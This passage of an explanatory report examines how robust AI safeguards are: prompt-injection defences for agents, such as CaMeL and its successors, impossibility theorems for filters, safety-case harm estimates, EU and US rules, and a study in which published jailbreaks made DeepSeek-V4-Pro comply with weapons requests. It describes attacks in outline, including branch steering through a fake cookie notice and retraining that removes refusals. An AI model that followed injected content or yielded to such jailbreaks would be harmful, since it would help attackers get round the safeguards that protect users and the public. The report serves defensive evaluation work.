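According to the paper's summary, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure assumes that the agent gets five tries and that someone can pick out the successful one. A user who gets one try would see about half that. The one-try comparison is slightly unfair to the design, though, because an unprotected agent would probably also fail some of these tasks if it ran them again.

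The paper's claim of a 19% improvement for small models has a similar problem, because it compares three protected attempts with what appears to be a single unprotected one. On the first attempt, the protected UI-TARS completed 51 of 339 tasks, while the unprotected version completed 60. Better planning models should narrow the gap, since the choice of planner affected the results far more than the choice of agent.

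### What an injection can still do

An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's plan may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan included dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on it and ended up on the attacker's website. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but attacks still succeeded. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because "click at this position" could mean closing a notice or confirming a payment.

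Even without branches, an attacker can corrupt the information in a permitted answer. In the restaurant example, CaMeL would stop the owner from using his planted line to access the user's email, but he might still get the booking.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that when agents work together, protecting each one with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. An injection that one agent reads may influence the steps another agent takes. Delegation is a natural weak point, because CaMeL treats the request it receives as trusted, and that request may come from an agent that has read untrusted text.

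Successors to CaMeL are mostly designed to be less restrictive or to catch problems earlier. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which labels information by how trusted and how confidential it is. FIDES hides a tool's result from the planner only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. The planner can therefore use more of what it finds, and it chooses one action at a time. This flexibility took many more tokens in Foerster and colleagues' tests, where their version of FIDES used about 30 times as many as an unprotected agent and their version of CaMeL used about twice as many.

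Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. In one of their examples, an agent in a security team may disconnect a computer $h$ from the network only with approval:

$$\text{Always}\,(\text{isolated}(h) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(h)).$$

A program called a model checker examines every path through the plan. If it finds one that disconnects the computer without approval, it returns that path so the planner can fix it. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the agent reached that step. CaMeLoT checks each plan as if its loops could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

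All these designs give up some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes on his blog, describes patterns that deliberately stop agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". This may not matter for an assistant that pays invoices, but it would seriously limit an agent whose job is to read an unfamiliar document and do what it says.

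### What no filter or wrapper can guarantee

Several papers prove that certain kinds of perfect defence are impossible. Their conclusions are only as broad as their assumptions.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can't do all three of the following: be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every prompt safe. Any two of these are possible together.

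Suppose, for example, that prompts are positions on a line from 0 to 1, the harm of the model's answer equals the position, and anything below 0.5 is safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, although 0.5 isn't safe. It could still move 0.51 down to 0.49, so this argument guarantees a failure only exactly at the threshold. To prove that a whole region stays unsafe, the paper also has to assume that harm rises faster than the wrapper can reduce it.

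Real prompts are separate strings of tokens and don't form a continuous line. The paper answers that a continuous surface can be fitted through any finite set of observations, but the guaranteed failure may then lie at a point that matches no prompt anyone could type. The theorem also excludes systems that reject some prompts, such as classifiers like Anthropic's.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some models, no efficient prompt filter with less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Roughly speaking, an attacker can disguise a request in a way that the model can undo but the filter can't. The paper acknowledges that the model in its proof is artificial, but the assumption about computing power is realistic, since developers use small filters to save money. The theorem covers only filters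 that see just the prompt, so it doesn't apply to filters that read the model's internal activity, as the probes in Anthropic's newer systems do.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model that processes instructions and data in the same way can't guarantee that data never acts as an instruction. The proof's assumptions exclude some unusual models, and it covers only defences inside the model. The paper recommends limiting the damage by separating privileges, as CaMeL does.

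None of these three theorems establishes how long an attacker would need to break a safeguard. A safeguard that takes a skilled team a year to break still counts as imperfect under all three, but most developers would be very happy to have it. The theorems do give a buyer good reason to distrust a vendor who promises that a prompt filter alone will stop every attack.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and the problem of specifying harm

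*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that safety standards for AI systems should be at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, because AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to go well beyond testing and supply evidence that justifies high confidence in safety. The proposed approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. According to the paper, this is feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

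The main objection is that nobody knows how to write a formal specification for many of the harms that matter most. The rule about disconnecting computers fits on one line, but "Do not help anyone make a chemical weapon" can't be specified that way, because the same answer can help one person with homework and give another the last step needed to make a weapon. A proof would need a world model that predicts what people do with what they learn. A developer could substitute something checkable, such as "the classifier rates the answer as harmless", but the guarantee would then be only as accurate as the classifier. *BEAVER* has the same limitation, since its bounds apply only to the test of acceptability that the user supplies.

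Proofs are becoming much easier to produce because AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of difficult mathematics and build the tools that do the proving. Over two months, two researchers had Anthropic's Claude write Vibecheck, the program that came second in the 2026 verification competition. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers list no wrong answers for it. A shortage of people who can write proofs is therefore a much weaker objection to guaranteed safety than it was in 2024.

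If a model has a jailbreak, even a better prover can't prove that it has none, and can at most find the jailbreak sooner. Developers would have to build a model without jailbreaks before anyone could prove that it has none. AI can also draft specifications, but people would still have to judge whether a draft captures what they mean by harm, and proof-checking would not catch a mistake in that judgment.

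Proofs about the ordinary software around a model take less work and could help sooner. For example, the bug in Anthropic's early classifier system broke the easily stated rule that nothing reaches the user after a flag. Developers could prove that the code that enforces blocks, bans accounts or runs an agent's plan follows such rules. Each proof would support one step of a safety case, but developers would still need attack tests to check whether the classifier flags the right texts.

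## Combining the evidence and keeping it current

Attack tests, repair records and proofs each support only part of the claim that a product is robust. A safety case combines them into one argument that the product is acceptably safe.

If a model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm, the developer can argue that it lacks the capability, and the strength of the safeguards hardly matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this argument an inability case. If the model is capable enough, the developer has to show that the safeguards prevent people who would misuse its help from getting it.

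The AI Security Institute divides this work into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about them, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute also recommends that third parties gather or check some of the evidence and criticise the final argument.

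### A claim and its supports

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through these steps for a hypothetical developer. The table below adapts its argument to an invented company whose assistant could help amateurs break into business networks. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than $5 million a year to the expected damage from such attacks.

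| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Helping amateurs is the only way the assistant could add that much damage | Tests of what the model can do without safeguards, judged by security experts | Experienced criminal groups may benefit too |
| Few amateurs can get past the refusals and classifiers | Timed attacks by paid testers who are more skilled than the amateurs | Attackers may find techniques that no tester tried |
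| Monitoring bans most of those who do | A record of when each tester would have lost his account, and a separate test of how hard it is to open a new one | Testers can't legally use stolen identities |
| The tested safeguards run on every route to the model | Configuration records and regular checks with known harmful requests | Someone may have left a route off the list |
| The company will repair or restrict the product within a month of a serious break | Emergency drills and past repair times | The next break may be harder to repair |

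All five sub-claims have to hold, so strong evidence for one can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. A thousand hours of red-teaming would support the claim about refusals and classifiers but not the one about repairs.

Clymer and colleagues' case covers only amateurs, defined as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer worried about ransomware gangs would need another case, using more skilled testers with bigger budgets.

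Much of the evidence in the outline is "expert assessment". Experts judge whether the test requests resemble what attackers would ask, how many attackers there are, and how much damage they do. An outline like this can therefore rest largely on guesses, but it lets an outsider dispute a particular guess. That is hard when a company publishes many test results and concludes that the model is safe.

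### From testers' hours to expected harm

In the example, testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests that the team building the safeguards has never seen. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's answer). The developer then plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

To convert these curves into harm, Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs $r$ answers and would get $Q$ of them a day from an unguarded model. Evading the safeguards adds $E(r)$ days. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is his chance of success after $t$ days with the unguarded model, his chance with the guarded one satisfies

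$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

For example, an attacker who gets two answers a day needs 30 days to collect 60. If evasion takes another 90 days, he needs 120 days instead of 30 to reach the same chance of success, and many amateurs will have given up by then.

Experts estimate how long attackers persist. The developer averages the chance of success over those durations and multiplies the average by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success. The developer then repeats the calculation for a world without the assistant and subtracts the result to get the harm that the assistant adds.

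Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They still prefer it to having no model, because a result like "seven hours to a universal jailbreak" isn't enough to decide whether to release a product.

### A worked estimate

A simpler version with single numbers in place of the curves is enough to see how the evidence fits together. All the numbers here are invented:

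- 200 people a year seriously try to use the assistant for a network attack.
- 10% of them could get past the refusals and classifiers within their budget.
- Monitoring bans 80% of those people before they get enough help, so 20% remain.
- The help raises the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 6%, an increase of 5 percentage points.
- Each successful attack does $10 million of damage.

The expected added damage per year is

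$$200 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.05 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$2\text{ million},$$

which is below the company's limit of $5 million. Four people a year get the help they want, and they cause one additional successful attack every five years on average.

The company couldn't check this estimate just by waiting. Even if the true risk were five times as high, there would be about a 37% chance of no additional attacks in a year.

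The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The most important evidence is therefore about whichever input could be wrong by the largest factor. The table changes one input at a time to a pessimistic but plausible value.

| Input | Original value | Pessimistic value | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 200 | 400 | $4 million |
| Share who get past refusals and classifiers | 10% | 100%, after someone posts a universal jailbreak | $20 million |
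| Share whom monitoring bans in time | 80% | 40% | $6 million |
| Added chance of success | 5 points | 10 points | $4 million |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $30 million | $6 million |

The share of attackers who succeed is the most important input, because one forum post could raise it tenfold overnight. It is also the input that attack tests measure. If 30 testers with the attackers' budget and at least their skill all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share, which is the value used in the example. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 testers, all failing, and the company would still have to consider what happens when someone publishes a jailbreak.

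The other inputs deserve more attention than they usually get. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) judges how much AI helps attackers by its effect on the speed, scale and depth of their operations. The calculation above assumes one attack per person. If the assistant lets an attacker target ten companies in the time one would have taken, the estimate is far too low, even if every test of the safeguards was perfect.

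### Layers that fail together

The calculation also assumes that monitoring catches 80% of the people who get past the classifiers. A company is more likely to know what share of all attackers it catches, which could be very different.

Suppose 20 of the 200 attackers can get past the classifiers, and monitoring misses 40 of the 200. If the two failures are independent, about four attackers evade both, and the added damage is $2 million. If the same disguise fools both the classifiers and the monitoring, all 20 may evade both, and the added damage rises to $10 million. If monitoring catches everyone who gets past the classifiers, the added damage is zero. All three cases are consistent with the published figures, a 10% break rate and an 80% ban rate.

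The company has to test its classifiers and its account bans on the same attacks to find out whether the two layers miss the same people. In Clymer and colleagues' main evaluation, testers keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate group of testers sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get back in after a ban. The company could use this setup to record which of the attempts that beat the classifiers would also have led to a ban.

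But there may be very few such attempts. If only three testers succeed and monitoring flags all three, the 95% lower bound on the ban rate is 37%. The company could give the three successful techniques, with variations, to more testers and count how many of those testers the monitoring flags.

### Routes without safeguards

A layer of defense works only while it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August.

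The contractors were a much narrower group than the public, so the added risk may have been small. But the gap is a problem for safety cases because the bounties and red-teaming that Anthropic ran in those months couldn't have revealed it. In Clymer and colleagues' outline, the evidence that safeguards stay in place consists of the developer's policies and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them, neither of which would reveal a mistake in the developer's configuration.

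Some routes without safeguards are deliberate. In 2025, Anthropic described how it manually vets certain users and gives them access to models whose output its classifiers don't restrict. A safety case has to cover those accounts too, including what happens if someone steals one.

Suppose 2% of the 200 attackers in the worked example found a route with neither classifiers nor monitoring. Those four people would roughly double the number who get help. A company can look for such routes with little effort by regularly sending a few known harmful requests through every product and type of account and checking that the classifiers respond.

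### How quickly a repair has to come

Since a universal jailbreak could appear at any time, Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if one does. Risk rises gradually in their simulation because attackers need time to use the model's help. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, so a policy of responding within one month is fast enough.

A cruder version of the calculation works for the invented company. With a universal jailbreak in circulation, added damage accumulates at $20 million a year instead of $2 million. If the company repairs the safeguards or restricts access after one month, the total for the year is about $3.5 million, within the limit. If it takes four months, the total is $8 million. The company can have one such break a year and stay within the limit, provided it responds within two months.

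Like the simulation, this calculation optimistically assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If three times as many people tried during that month, the year's total would be about $6.8 million. Some attacks may also take only days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work for harms that happen faster than a developer can respond, and leave that problem open.

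### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's rules nor California's law on frontier developers sets a pass mark for robustness, and federal testing in the United States is voluntary.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. These duties began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, get access to models for its own tests, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first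 requests for information*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and retraining attacks. The code is voluntary, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Each developer defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them, leave a safety margin in case attackers get around the safeguards, and hold back any model that doesn't meet the criteria.

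The evidence that a signatory must produce is more specific:

- It tests its safeguards under attack with methods that are at least state of the art. A list of old jailbreaks would probably not satisfy this.
- It gives its evaluation teams enough time, for which the code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.
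- It reports the results to the AI Office before release, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- It explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

This report to the AI Office is close to a safety case. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

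Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, for models already shown to be comparably safe and for developers who can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access, and can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. This is much better than agreements that let a developer veto publication.

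In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the office enforces definitions that come partly from the companies. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

The code's rules against the theft of model weights offer a model for stricter rules on jailbreaks. They define one kind of attacker precisely, as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The code has no comparable definition for jailbreaks. A single maximum attack success rate would be a poor legal standard, because a developer could meet it by choosing weak attackers. But the AI Office could specify the attacker, the hours allowed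 and how detailed a model's answer must be to count as a successful jailbreak, and require every developer to publish the result. Buyers could then compare products even without a legal pass mark.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own frameworks for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and lets them set the thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, with SB 53 and similar legislation from New York and Illinois. The Illinois bill was still awaiting signature in June 2026. The draft federal bill's testing programme would also be voluntary.

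DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would override state rules on the development of models for three years but not rules on their deployment. Safeguards involve both stages, since developers test them with attacks before release and monitor accounts afterwards. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thinks its broad override of state laws makes it harmful on balance. In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in early August, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images.

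FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is closer to a pass mark than any of these, but it has no legal force.

### When a result expires

A robustness result can become outdated even if the product doesn't change. This happened in February 2026, when the UK institute's automated attack defeated the best-defended systems. Testers can prepare for this by deciding in advance which events should make them test again.

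| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates or replaces the model | A stronger model may understand disguised requests that its classifiers miss, and model-specific probes need retraining | All attack tests, including every jailbreak known to work on earlier models |
| The developer changes a classifier or its threshold | The balance between blocked attacks and refused customers shifts | Adaptive attacks and the test of harmless requests |
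| Someone publishes a new technique or a stronger automated attacker | The original testers didn't have it | Adaptive attacks that start from the new technique |
| The developer patches a reported jailbreak | The patch may stop only that wording | Variations on the jailbreak, written by people who haven't seen the patch |
| More people get access, or the product gets new tools | More attackers are searching, and each success may do more harm | The estimate of harm, and attacks that use the new tools |
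| Monitoring finds a successful attack or an unprotected route | One of the sub-claims was false | Tests of that sub-claim and of any others that relied on the same assumption |

Patches are easy to overrate. For example, Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its repaired Fable 5 classifier covers only the technique that Amazon reported. Suppose a patch stops the original jailbreak and 27 of 30 variations. If one variation in ten still works, an attacker who tries ten has about a 65% chance of finding one that works. Clymer and colleagues suggest a good way to test patching when jailbreaks are rare. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes many variations of it, gives each to a different tester and measures how much help the testers get before the next patch.

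Wider access raises the risk of a jailbreak, which is easy to overlook because the safeguards don't change. If each user has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of finding and publishing a universal jailbreak, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance per year of producing one. With 100,000 users it is nearly certain. Jailbreaks may also circulate privately. Anthropic has hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them, and the hypothetical developer in the example safety case buys jailbreaks when their price falls to what an amateur could pay.

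The EU code similarly requires signatories to revise their reports when a condition they listed in advance occurs, when a model or its use changes materially, after serious incidents and near misses, or when new developments undermine the earlier tests. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Signatories must also send updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

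The six-month rule, however, has an odd exception that lets a developer skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. But attacks improve whether or not the model changes, and without a change to the model, nobody is prompted to revisit its old results. The developer would still have to act on a new attack that it knew undermined its tests, but it would no longer have to look for one every six months. A buyer should ask for the date of the last adaptive test as well as the date of the last report.

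### An old jailbreak in a new model

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) give an example of a weakness that survived a new release. In May 2026 they tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but with each of three jailbreaks it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

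Someone had already published the most successful of the three jailbreaks on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro every time without changes. The researchers estimated that it would take an attacker about 15 minutes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. None required expertise in machine learning, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

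Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service, so the result applies to the product the company sold as well as to the downloadable model. DeepSeek could have found the weakness in a few minutes before release by trying known jailbreaks for its previous model. It either did not run this check or released the model anyway. In a report without attack tests, the model would have looked excellent because it refused every direct request.

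These figures are for the May version. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that a later version, labelled 0813, refused none of 840 security tasks. Fireworks sells access to the model and presents the lack of refusals as an advantage, which it may well be for security teams. The tasks involved vulnerabilities in real software, so they don't show whether the three jailbreaks still work. Someone would have to rerun the jailbreaks on the new version to find out.

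Even if the new version resists them, the copies of the old one that people have already downloaded will not.

### Models with public weights

Most of the sub-claims in the invented company's safety case are unavailable to a developer that publishes its weights, because they depend on classifiers, bans and repairs. In the worked example, everyone who tries now gets the help, so the added damage is

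$$200 \times 0.05 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$100\text{ million a year},$$

or 50 times the estimate for the guarded product. Better refusal training would hardly change this, because attackers can remove it.

*Illusory Safety* (FAR.AI, 2025) reported that retraining made an open-weight DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests, as it did models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that customers could retrain through the companies' own services. Earlier work by FAR.AI had found that larger and more capable models could be more vulnerable to some of these attacks. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so it doesn't show how much work it would take to stop a current model from refusing.

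Tamper resistance is a safeguard's ability to survive such changes. Some developers hope to achieve it by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes the refusals still can't get much of that knowledge from it. One method, unlearning, tries to erase the knowledge after training, but Clymer and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can get around current unlearning methods. Another is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which the UK institute considered promising but unproven. Much of this material has legitimate uses, so leaving it out may make the model worse at ordinary science. An attacker can also supply the missing material by retraining the model on it or putting it in the prompt.

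The top claim of a safety case for an open-weight model must therefore be that the model adds little harm even after an attacker has removed its safeguards and retrained it as well as his budget allows. In the worked example, staying below $5 million would require the model to raise each attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.25 percentage points, instead of 5. Testers would need the weights, a realistic computing budget and the dangerous material that an attacker could collect. They would then compare how well people do with the retrained model and with existing tools.

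The developer can also argue that society is prepared. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the worked estimate, better defences would lower an attacker's chance of success or the damage they cause. This argument also needs evidence, for instance that operators of vulnerable networks have installed the fixes. The developer usually has no control over whether they do.

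The case for an open-weight model also has to hold for much longer. If the case for a closed model turns out to be wrong, the developer can withdraw the model. Copies of an open-weight model will still be around when attackers have cheaper computing power and better retraining methods, so the developer should set a larger safety margin before release and test with more computing power than today's attackers can afford.
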